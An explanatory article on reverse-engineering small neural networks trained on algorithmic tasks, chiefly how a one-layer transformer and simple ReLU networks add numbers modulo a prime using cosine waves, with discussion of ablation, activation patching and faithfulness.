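# Reverse-engineered algorithms in neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks

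## What it takes to reverse-engineer a small network

A neural network is a large formula whose constants, called weights, are set by training. An optimizer adjusts them in small steps until the formula gives good outputs on a set of examples. No programmer chooses the method of calculation, and the finished weights are tables of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the method from those tables. It produces a mechanistic account, which describes, precisely enough to test by experiment, how a network's weights and activations (the intermediate values on a given input) compute its output.

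Much of the most detailed reverse-engineering work concerns small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, in which an exact rule determines the correct output. Examples include adding two numbers modulo 113, sorting a list and matching brackets. In Bau Lab's monthly series *Mech Interp Puzzles*, readers try to reverse-engineer networks that find the largest number in a list or count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

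Algorithmic tasks make a network easier to reverse-engineer because the researcher knows the correct output for every input and can often test every input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list. Researchers can also write down candidate algorithms before examining the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed 56 formulas in AND, OR and negation for XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

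A network's outputs do not reveal which algorithm it uses. A network that sorts perfectly might compare numbers in pairs or count how many entries are smaller than each one, and the outputs would be the same either way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give this as a common motive for looking inside networks.

Researchers also turned to small algorithmic datasets to study grokking, a puzzling jump in accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs. It fitted those early but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. They divide this training into three phases, which they call memorization, circuit formation and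 cleanup.

### Numbers that wrap around

Arithmetic modulo P keeps only the remainder after division by P. A clock face does this with P = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modulo 4, the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 3 + 2 = 1 because 5 divided by 4 leaves remainder 1.

Numbers that wrap around after 3 fit on a circle, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Adding 3 and 2 then means turning by 270° and another 180°. The total, 450°, is the same direction as 90°, which is the position of 1.

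The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of P values as a sum of waves that repeat every P steps. For example, the list 3, 1, −1, 1, with one value for each number modulo 4, is a sum of multiples of four waves: the constant 1, 1, 1, 1; the cosine 1, 0, −1, 0; the sine 0, 1, 0, −1; and the alternating wave 1, −1, 1, −1. We find each wave's coefficient by multiplying the list and the wave entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the wave's squared entries. The cosine's coefficient is (3 + 0 + 1 + 0)/2 = 2. The constant's is 1 and the other two are 0, so the list is the constant plus twice the cosine.

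For P = 113, the waves are the constant and, for each frequency k from 1 to 56, the pair $\cos(2\pi k a/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/113)$. That makes 113 waves for 113 values, so the rewriting loses no information. The rewriting is useful because a table whose entries look like noise may need only a handful of waves, in which case researchers call it sparse in the Fourier basis. A table of random numbers would need all 113 waves.

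### One input through a one-layer transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces in a language model and whole numbers in this case. Nanda and colleagues gave theirs three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and read the answer from its output at the equals sign. If a = 70 and b = 50, the sum is 120, so the correct answer modulo 113 is 7.

The embedding comes first. It looks up a vector of 128 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that marks the position:

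$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E t_i + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is all zeros except for a 1 in the place of token i, so multiplying by the matrix $W_E$ picks out one column. Each of the three resulting vectors is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at a token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

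So far the vector at the equals sign contains nothing about 70 or 50. Attention brings that information over, and it is the only step at which anything crosses from one position to another. The layer has four heads. Head j compares the vector at the equals sign (position 2, counting from 0) with the vector at every position and gets one score for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

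$$A^j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x^{(0)\top} W_K^{j\top} W_Q^j\, x_2^{(0)}\big)$$

The head averages the three vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by two more matrices and adds the result to the stream at the equals sign:

$$x^{(1)} = x_2^{(0)} + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j \,\big(x^{(0)} A^j\big)$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head performs two separable operations. The product of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ determines where the head reads from, and the product of $W_O$ and $W_V$ determines what it writes. In the trained addition network, only 0.1% to 0.4% of each head's attention from the equals sign goes to the equals sign itself, so almost all of it is divided between the 70 and the 50.

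Next comes the MLP layer, which works on each position separately; only the equals sign matters for the answer. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 512 values, sets the negative ones to zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 128 numbers. Leaving constant offsets aside,

$$x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x^{(1)})$$

The 512 values after the ReLU are the activations of the layer's neurons. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the stream into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The network is right if the logit for 7 is the largest. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The finished network's loss is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

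When Nanda and colleagues cut the direct route by which $x^{(1)}$ bypasses the MLP layer, accuracy did not change. The logits are therefore approximately the neuron activations multiplied by a single matrix, $W_L = W_U W_{out}$. But cutting out the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing.

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. At each step, it uses the same formula to compute the new state from the old state and the new token. Without attention, it can't look back at earlier tokens, so the vector must hold any information from them that later steps use.

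### From patterns to interventions

The easiest evidence to get for a mechanistic account is a pattern in the weights. When Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable size, which is unlikely to be chance. But a network may not use every pattern in its weights. In this case, later layers made significant use of only 5 of those 6 frequencies.

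A network can also perform an algorithmic task well without showing a readable attention pattern. The textbook way to match brackets keeps a stack of open ones, and an attention head that clearly reflected this method would attend to the last bracket still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers that exceeded 97% accuracy on brackets but typically showed no such pattern. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that attention spread evenly over all positions can still allow optimal prediction. Inspecting only one head or matrix is therefore risky even on a very simple task.

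The fraction of variance explained puts a number on a pattern. If $y_i$ are the measured values, $\bar y$ their mean and $\hat y_i$ the values that a proposed formula gives, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect formula and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. In the addition network, a sum of five cosine waves with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in all 113³ logits (about 1.4 million numbers), which is very unlikely to happen by luck. The other 5% might be noise or a second mechanism that matters on some inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places observations of this sort on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal evidence. They show that two things go together, but a researcher has to change one of them to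 show that it affects the other.

Ablation is the crudest such change. It removes a part of the network, or replaces it with something uninformative, to test the effect on the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits of the addition network raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. A harmful ablation suggests that the network needed the part on the inputs tested, but the harm may also come from giving later layers activations they never normally receive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning as an activation. They consider the dataset average slightly more principled, and generally recommend values from a run on another input. A harmless ablation is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. In language models, researchers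 have found backup heads that restore roughly 70% of the lost effect when the main head is removed.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, we can run the addition network on 70 + 50, save a vector, and use it to overwrite the same vector in a run on 30 + 50. If the answer moves from 80 to 7, the saved vector carried whatever distinguishes 70 from 30. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can give different results. Suppose component C outputs A AND B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, so restoring components one at a time finds only C. Corrupting A alone breaks the output, so corrupting them one at a time finds all three. If C computes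 A OR B instead, restoring finds all three and corrupting finds only C.

Patching results hold only for the kinds of input pairs that the researcher tried. This is much less of a worry for an algorithmic task, which can have few enough inputs to cover. The results still depend on the assumptions about the network listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), including that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. This assumption can fail. As *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) recounts, a patch can flip a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model does not use, and still pass the usual checks for sufficiency and necessity.

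A more demanding test replaces a component with the formula that supposedly describes it, so the formula has to supply a usable number on every input. Nanda and colleagues found that a quadratic expression in the sine and cosine waves of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. They replaced these neurons with their expressions and left the other 79 alone. Accuracy did not change and the loss rose by 3%. When they kept only the terms their proposed algorithm uses, the loss fell by 77%.

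That last result strongly supports the claim that these terms produce the right answers. It also shows that the formula differs from the network, since an exact copy would have left the loss unchanged. A formula for a neuron's value does not explain how the earlier layers compute it, so each step needs its own test.

Researchers can also skip training and set the weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026 the smallest hand-built entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. A hand-built network proves that the architecture can represent an algorithm but is no evidence that training finds it. The gap between 10 and 62 parameters is a reason to doubt that it would.

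### Faithfulness and rival explanations

All of these tests assess faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes and not only what it outputs. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly (formal measures of completeness are a separate and more recent effort). Instead, they usually keep the circuit, meaning the components and connections in the explanation, replace the signals from everything else, and check how close the outputs stay to the original.

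That substitute can pick the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the full model's answers less well on fresh prompts. This happens partly because the retained components receive replaced inputs and so compute under abnormal conditions. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs selected for the test. But agreement on fresh prompts is also measured from outputs under replacement, so the study shows that two reasonable output scores often disagree and leaves open which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

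Even an explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found places in the network where each matched perfectly under intervention.

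How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single true decomposition, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Their argument is persuasive when two accounts describe different levels of detail, such as a cell and an organ. The XOR accounts are harder to reconcile because they have the same level of detail and the same purpose, but place different gates in different parts of the network. A more demanding task may allow fewer such accounts. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid readings fell as they added gates, up to four. But the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

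## How a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113

Much of the later work on modular addition starts from Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of the one-layer transformer described above, which has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step in most transformers that would have complicated the formulas. They trained the network for 40,000 passes over the training pairs, with strong weight decay. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if this lowers the loss enough to offset the pull.

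Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm and named it Fourier multiplication. Later papers usually call it the clock algorithm because it adds two numbers by adding two angles.

### The algorithm

For a frequency k, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and place the number a on a circle at the angle $w_k a$. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are about 3.2° apart. At frequency 14 they are about 44.6° apart, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle 14 times. The network uses five such circles, one for each of its key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

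The embedding supplies the coordinates of both inputs on each circle: $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the same network, points out that these sines and cosines are easy to compute. The embedding is a lookup table with one entry per number, so it can hold any function of those numbers.

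The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum. Write $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ for the two angles. The sum is at the angle $\theta_a + \theta_b$, and the angle addition formulas from trigonometry give its coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

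Moving 113 steps around the circle returns to the starting point, so a + b and a + b − 113 are at the same angle, and the network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This formula also contains products, but $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each answer. They can therefore be weights in $W_L$, the matrix that maps neuron activations to logits. The same matrix adds up the five frequencies, with some positive coefficient $\alpha_k$ for each:

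$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Arithmetic modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5, so the sum is 8 and the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1 each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.9010, 0.4339) and the number 5 has (−0.2225, −0.9749). The addition formulas give

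$$\cos = (-0.9010)(-0.2225) - (0.4339)(-0.9749) = 0.623$$

$$\sin = (0.4339)(-0.2225) + (-0.9010)(-0.9749) = 0.782$$

which is the point at 51.4°, the position of 1. Modulo 7 there are only three frequencies, and they score the seven possible answers as follows.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
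| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores highest, but 0 and 2 are close behind at 0.623. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so answers close to the correct one at one frequency are far from it at another. With all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

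The problem is much worse modulo 113, where the runner-up scores 0.998 at any single frequency. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only changes which answers come close. At frequency 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. Those answers score −0.99 at frequency 35. Answers that are off by 16 score well at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but their score is negative at frequency 52.

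If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.59. Each of the five cosines would need a coefficient of a little over 4 to put the correct answer 10 logits ahead. A single cosine would need roughly 6,500 for the same lead, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

The network also doesn't need anything like all 56 frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, analysed a sum of m equally weighted cosines whose frequencies are drawn at random. They proved that for modulus n, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

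$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their experiments, single-frequency networks were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

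### The evidence from the trained network

The weakest of the four lines of evidence is that periodic patterns appear from the embedding through to the logits. Any quantity that depends on a and b forms a table of 113 × 113 values, and we can rewrite that table as a sum of 12,769 products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Nanda and colleagues found only 20 products of significant size in the logits. These were the four combinations of sine and cosine at each of the five key frequencies, as the addition formulas require.

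The matrix $W_L$ provides a sharper test. It has 113 × 512 entries, but the algorithm predicts that its output should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each key frequency:

$$W_L \approx \sum_k \cos(w_k c)\,u_k^\top + \sin(w_k c)\,v_k^\top$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 weights, one for each neuron. The part of $W_L$ that this formula misses is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. $W_L$ is therefore very nearly of rank 10, so the 512 neurons affect the answer almost entirely through ten weighted sums.

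If the account is right, each of those sums should be a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, with a coefficient of 44.6, and $\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$, with a coefficient of −43.6. The addition formula requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measurement did not force that result. A single multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ explained 93.2% of the variance in this sum. Across all ten sums, the figure ranged from 93.2% to 98.2%. This is probably the most convincing observational evidence in the account, because it shows that the network contains the intermediate result the algorithm requires.

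Individual neurons are messier. As described earlier, 433 of the 512 fit a quadratic expression in the waves of one frequency. The neurons also keep the frequencies apart on the output side: the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of frequency 14. But a single neuron does not compute the cosine of a sum. Nanda and Lieberum wrote out one neuron at frequency 42. With $x = w_{42}a$ and $y = w_{42}b$, its activation is approximately

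$$109 - 39(\cos x + \cos y) - 76(\sin x + \sin y) + 36(\cos x \sin y + \sin x \cos y) - 10\cos x\cos y + 38 \sin x \sin y$$

The product terms can be rearranged into $36\sin(x+y) - 24\cos(x+y) + 14\cos(x-y)$. The neuron therefore mixes useful terms in $a+b$ with unhelpful terms in $a$ alone, $b$ alone and $a-b$. The unhelpful terms almost completely cancel in the logits because $W_L$ combines many neurons whose unwanted parts offset one another.

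The ablations described earlier show that the network depends on these components. Removing any one key frequency from the logits hurt performance, but removing any one of the other 51 did not, and removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten weighted sums of the neurons, the loss halved. When they deleted those sums and kept everything else in the neurons, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Repeating these kinds of removal throughout training gives the measures known as restricted and excluded loss.

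Nanda and Lieberum found that the finished network still does slightly better on its training pairs than on the rest, so some memorization remains. This presumably acts as noise on unseen pairs, which would explain why deleting most of the network's output components improves it. The 70% reduction in loss is a smaller improvement than it sounds. When the loss is this low, it almost equals the probability given to wrong answers, so cutting it by 70% is equivalent to adding about 1.2 to the correct logit on every input. The damage from deleting the key components is far larger and is better evidence for the account.

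### Other networks and multiplication

The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each learned to use three or four key frequencies, mostly different from the original network's. Removing all of a network's key frequencies raised its loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11.

They also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized was using some version of the algorithm. Most of the fits support this, but one supports it only weakly. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, they identified just two key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits, even though the loss was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The network may have used other frequencies that they missed,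 or it may have computed the answer partly in another way.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) limited most of the weights in a transformer of the same dimensions to −1 and 1, hoping it would learn a simpler, discrete algorithm instead. A few frequencies still dominated the embedding, but with more noise, and single-frequency formulas fitted the neurons less well. Li cautions that these patterns do not establish which algorithm the network learned. Later researchers have raised the same doubt about other networks with periodic weights.

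*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the frequencies a trained network appears to use for multiplication modulo 113 depend on the order in which one lists the numbers. Earlier studies had found that networks used all the frequencies, which made multiplication look like a counterexample. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1, just as 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

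Nguyen used the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its Fourier energy at one frequency. With the numbers listed by exponent, 496 did, and the embedding had four key frequencies. About 80% of the random seeds Nguyen tried gave this result. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of patterns without ablations, but it is a useful warning that a table can look like noise just because the researcher chose the wrong waves.

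### Where the multiplication happens

The addition formulas need products such as $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, where $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$. A matrix can't produce these products, because it only rescales its inputs and adds them. In this network they can come from attention, which multiplies values by attention weights, or from the ReLU in the MLP layer.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the attention part in some detail. In every head, the attention from the equals sign to a is close to

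$$A = \tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b) + \beta(\sin\theta_a - \sin\theta_b)$$

for a single frequency, with 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance explained. Nearly all the remaining attention, 1 − A, goes to b. To see how a product arises, take a simplified head with β = 0 that copies the value $\cos\theta_a$ from a and $\cos\theta_b$ from b. Its output is

$$A\cos\theta_a + (1-A)\cos\theta_b = \tfrac12(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) + \alpha(\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b)^2$$

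and expanding the square gives the term $-2\alpha\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, which is one of the products needed. The softmax hardly matters beyond this. When Nanda and colleagues replaced it with the best-fitting linear function, the loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Only two of the four heads form products in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two have opposite attention patterns at frequency 42 and copy almost the same values, so their products cancel. Together they add only the plain waves of a and b to the residual stream, at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate for this.

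That leaves frequencies 14, 41 and 42, whose products must come from the ReLU. Nanda and Lieberum describe this as very surprising, but they show that a ReLU can approximate a product:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos x + \cos y) \approx 0.71 + 0.695(\cos x + \cos y) + 0.43\cos x\cos y$$

The product comes with unwanted terms, as in the neuron written out above. The 2023 account shows that $W_L$ removes them, but it doesn't explain why the trained neurons have the weights that make this work. Some smaller details are also unexplained, such as the purpose of the embedding's little-used sixth frequency and of one cluster of neurons whose values the ReLU leaves unchanged because they are active on every input.

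Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this is a serious gap. Nanda and colleagues describe what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but the only way to check that one produces the other is to run the layer on every possible input. By Yip and colleagues' standard, a description that can only be checked this way does not explain the layer at all. Their criticism seems right for the ReLU step, although it does not undermine the evidence about what the layer's output contains.

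Attention and the MLP layer may also divide the work differently in different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that, in an image generator that performs modular addition, the product terms are already present before the MLP layer's non-linear function. Yip and colleagues explain the ReLU step for transformers whose attention is fixed and equal, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain it for two-layer networks with no attention. Neither explanation directly covers the original network, where attention depends on the inputs and forms some of the products before the ReLU.

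## Weights for modular arithmetic written down by formula

Nanda and colleagues' account of the one-layer transformer does not explain how a ReLU layer produces products of cosines. That step is easier to follow in a network without attention. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for all the weights of such a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has p input weights for the first number, a, and another p for the second, b. It adds the weight for a to the weight for b and squares the sum. The logit for an answer c is a weighted sum of these squares.

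### Cosines with random phases

Every neuron has a frequency k, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, and two phases φ and χ, which are angles that shift its waves. Gromov's weights for a, b and c are

$$\cos(wa+\varphi),\qquad \cos(wb+\chi),\qquad \cos(wc+\varphi+\chi)$$

The frequencies run through all possible values. The input phases φ and χ are random, and the output phase must be their sum. Expanding the square and multiplying by the output weight gives several waves, of which only $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ has no phase. This wave peaks when c is the correct answer. Over many neurons, the phase-free waves add up, while the others mostly cancel because their phases are random.

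The formula is therefore approximate, and its accuracy depends on the number of neurons. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) put these weights into untrained networks for addition modulo 97. The networks got 62% of sums right with 32 neurons, 96% with 64, and 99.97% with 128.

Gromov also trained such networks by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Their weights became nearly periodic, and the output phase was usually close to the sum of the input phases. The trained networks reached full accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, presumably because trained phases can cancel better than random ones. Yip and colleagues object that nearly periodic weights are not enough to show that a trained network follows the formula. This is fair, although Gromov also measured the phases, which tests another part of the formula.

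Swaroop ran a stronger test on trained ReLU networks, replacing all the weights with pure cosines that kept only each neuron's frequency and phases. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 99.98% to 99.96%. But in networks trained with 30% of their labels corrupted, the same replacement raised accuracy from 0.4% to 94%. A replacement can therefore be much more accurate than the original network, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the two compute in the same way.

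A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), rules out most alternatives to Gromov's weights as the best solution. It applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, and the best weights are those with the largest margin, meaning the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one for weights of a fixed size. In a network with the largest margin, every neuron must have cosine weights at a single frequency and obey the phase rule, and every frequency must appear. The theorem uses a non-standard measure of size, and it does not cover the transformer described above, which uses only five frequencies.

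### One neuron's contribution

He and colleagues studied a version in which both inputs share one list of weights. Both inputs then have the same phase φ, so the output phase should be 2φ. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23 and found this doubling in its neurons. The phases were spread evenly around the circle, all 11 frequencies were present, and the weights had similar sizes.

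To see what one neuron adds to the logits, start with the sum of its two input weights:

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)$$

He and colleagues use squaring in place of ReLU for this calculation. The square is

$$2\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big[1+\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)\big]$$

Multiplying by the output weight $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$ gives the neuron's contribution to the logit for c:

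$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\big]$$

Squaring doubles the phase, and the output weight has the same doubled phase, so the two cancel in the first term. That term is the signal. The other two are noise that depends on φ, and the first of them is twice as large as the signal. A single neuron is therefore a poor guide to the answer. (The factor in front, which depends on a − b, becomes important when comparing the algorithms of different networks.)

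### How the noise cancels

When three neurons have the same frequency and phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, both noise terms cancel and the signal triples. The doubled phases are 0°, 240° and 480°, and 480° is the same direction as 120°, so the three copies of the first noise term are 120° apart and add up to zero. The second noise term cancels in the same way. Larger groups of evenly spaced phases also work, except groups of four, because their quadrupled phases all coincide.

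With N neurons at each frequency, what remains at one frequency is $N\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The usual formulas for products of cosines turn this into

$$\tfrac{N}{2}\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w(2b-c))\Big]$$

The last two terms peak at the wrong answers 2a and 2b. For p = 23, there are 11 frequencies, and a sum of cosines over them is 11 if all the cosines peak and −0.5 otherwise, just as the sums modulo 7 were 3 and −0.5. For 3 + 5, the logits in units of N/2 are as follows.

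| Answer c | Calculation | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the correct answer | 11 − 0.25 − 0.25 | 10.5 |
| 6 and 10, twice each input | −0.5 + 5.5 − 0.25 | 4.75 |
| The other 20 answers | −0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 | −1 |

The correct answer leads by 5.75 units, and larger weights can make that lead as large as necessary. When a = b, all three peaks coincide and the correct answer scores 22.

Sharing the input weights causes the false peaks. In Gromov's version, the wave that peaks at 2a still has the phase φ − χ, so it cancels along with the rest of the noise.

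He and colleagues tested how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters by building networks of 128 neurons with weights of a fixed size. With evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to an arc of 72°, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 expected from guessing. Widening the arc from 216° to 288° made the loss slightly worse, probably because the doubled phases have to balance, and they balance less well over 288° than over 216°.

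### Why ReLU can stand in for squaring

He and colleagues trained their network with ReLU and then swapped in other activation functions without retraining.

| Activation function | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% |
| Absolute value | 100% |
| $z^2$, $z^4$ or $z^8$ | 100% |
| $e^z$ | 100% |
| $z$ | 4.1% |
| $z^3$ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3% accuracy. The functions that fail are odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input only changes the sign of the output. Any function is the sum of an odd part and an even part, which does not depend on the input's sign. For ReLU, the odd part is z/2 and the even part is |z|/2.

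The phases explain why only the even part of the activation function counts. Neurons of phase φ and φ + 180° have opposite inputs to their activation functions but the same output weights, because their output phases, 2φ and 2φ + 360°, are equivalent. When their contributions are added, the odd parts cancel and the even parts double. If the phases are evenly spread, nearly every neuron has such a partner. The swapping test is good evidence for this account, which correctly predicts which activation functions work and which fail.

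This rule depends on how the phases are arranged and does not hold for every network that adds. Swaroop's networks, trained with the odd function tanh, reached 99.6% accuracy with a different phase rule. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two neurons are enough with a sine activation, which is also odd. One neuron can compute $\sin(w(a+b))$ directly, and the other can add 45° to the angle of each input to compute $\cos(w(a+b))$.

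ReLU needs many more neurons than squaring does. In Swaroop's untrained networks, 128 ReLU neurons with Gromov's weights got only 75% of sums right, and it took 512 to reach 99.99%. Gromov had observed that the weights work with ReLU but had no proof. Swaroop supplied one by averaging over the random phases. On average, one neuron adds

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

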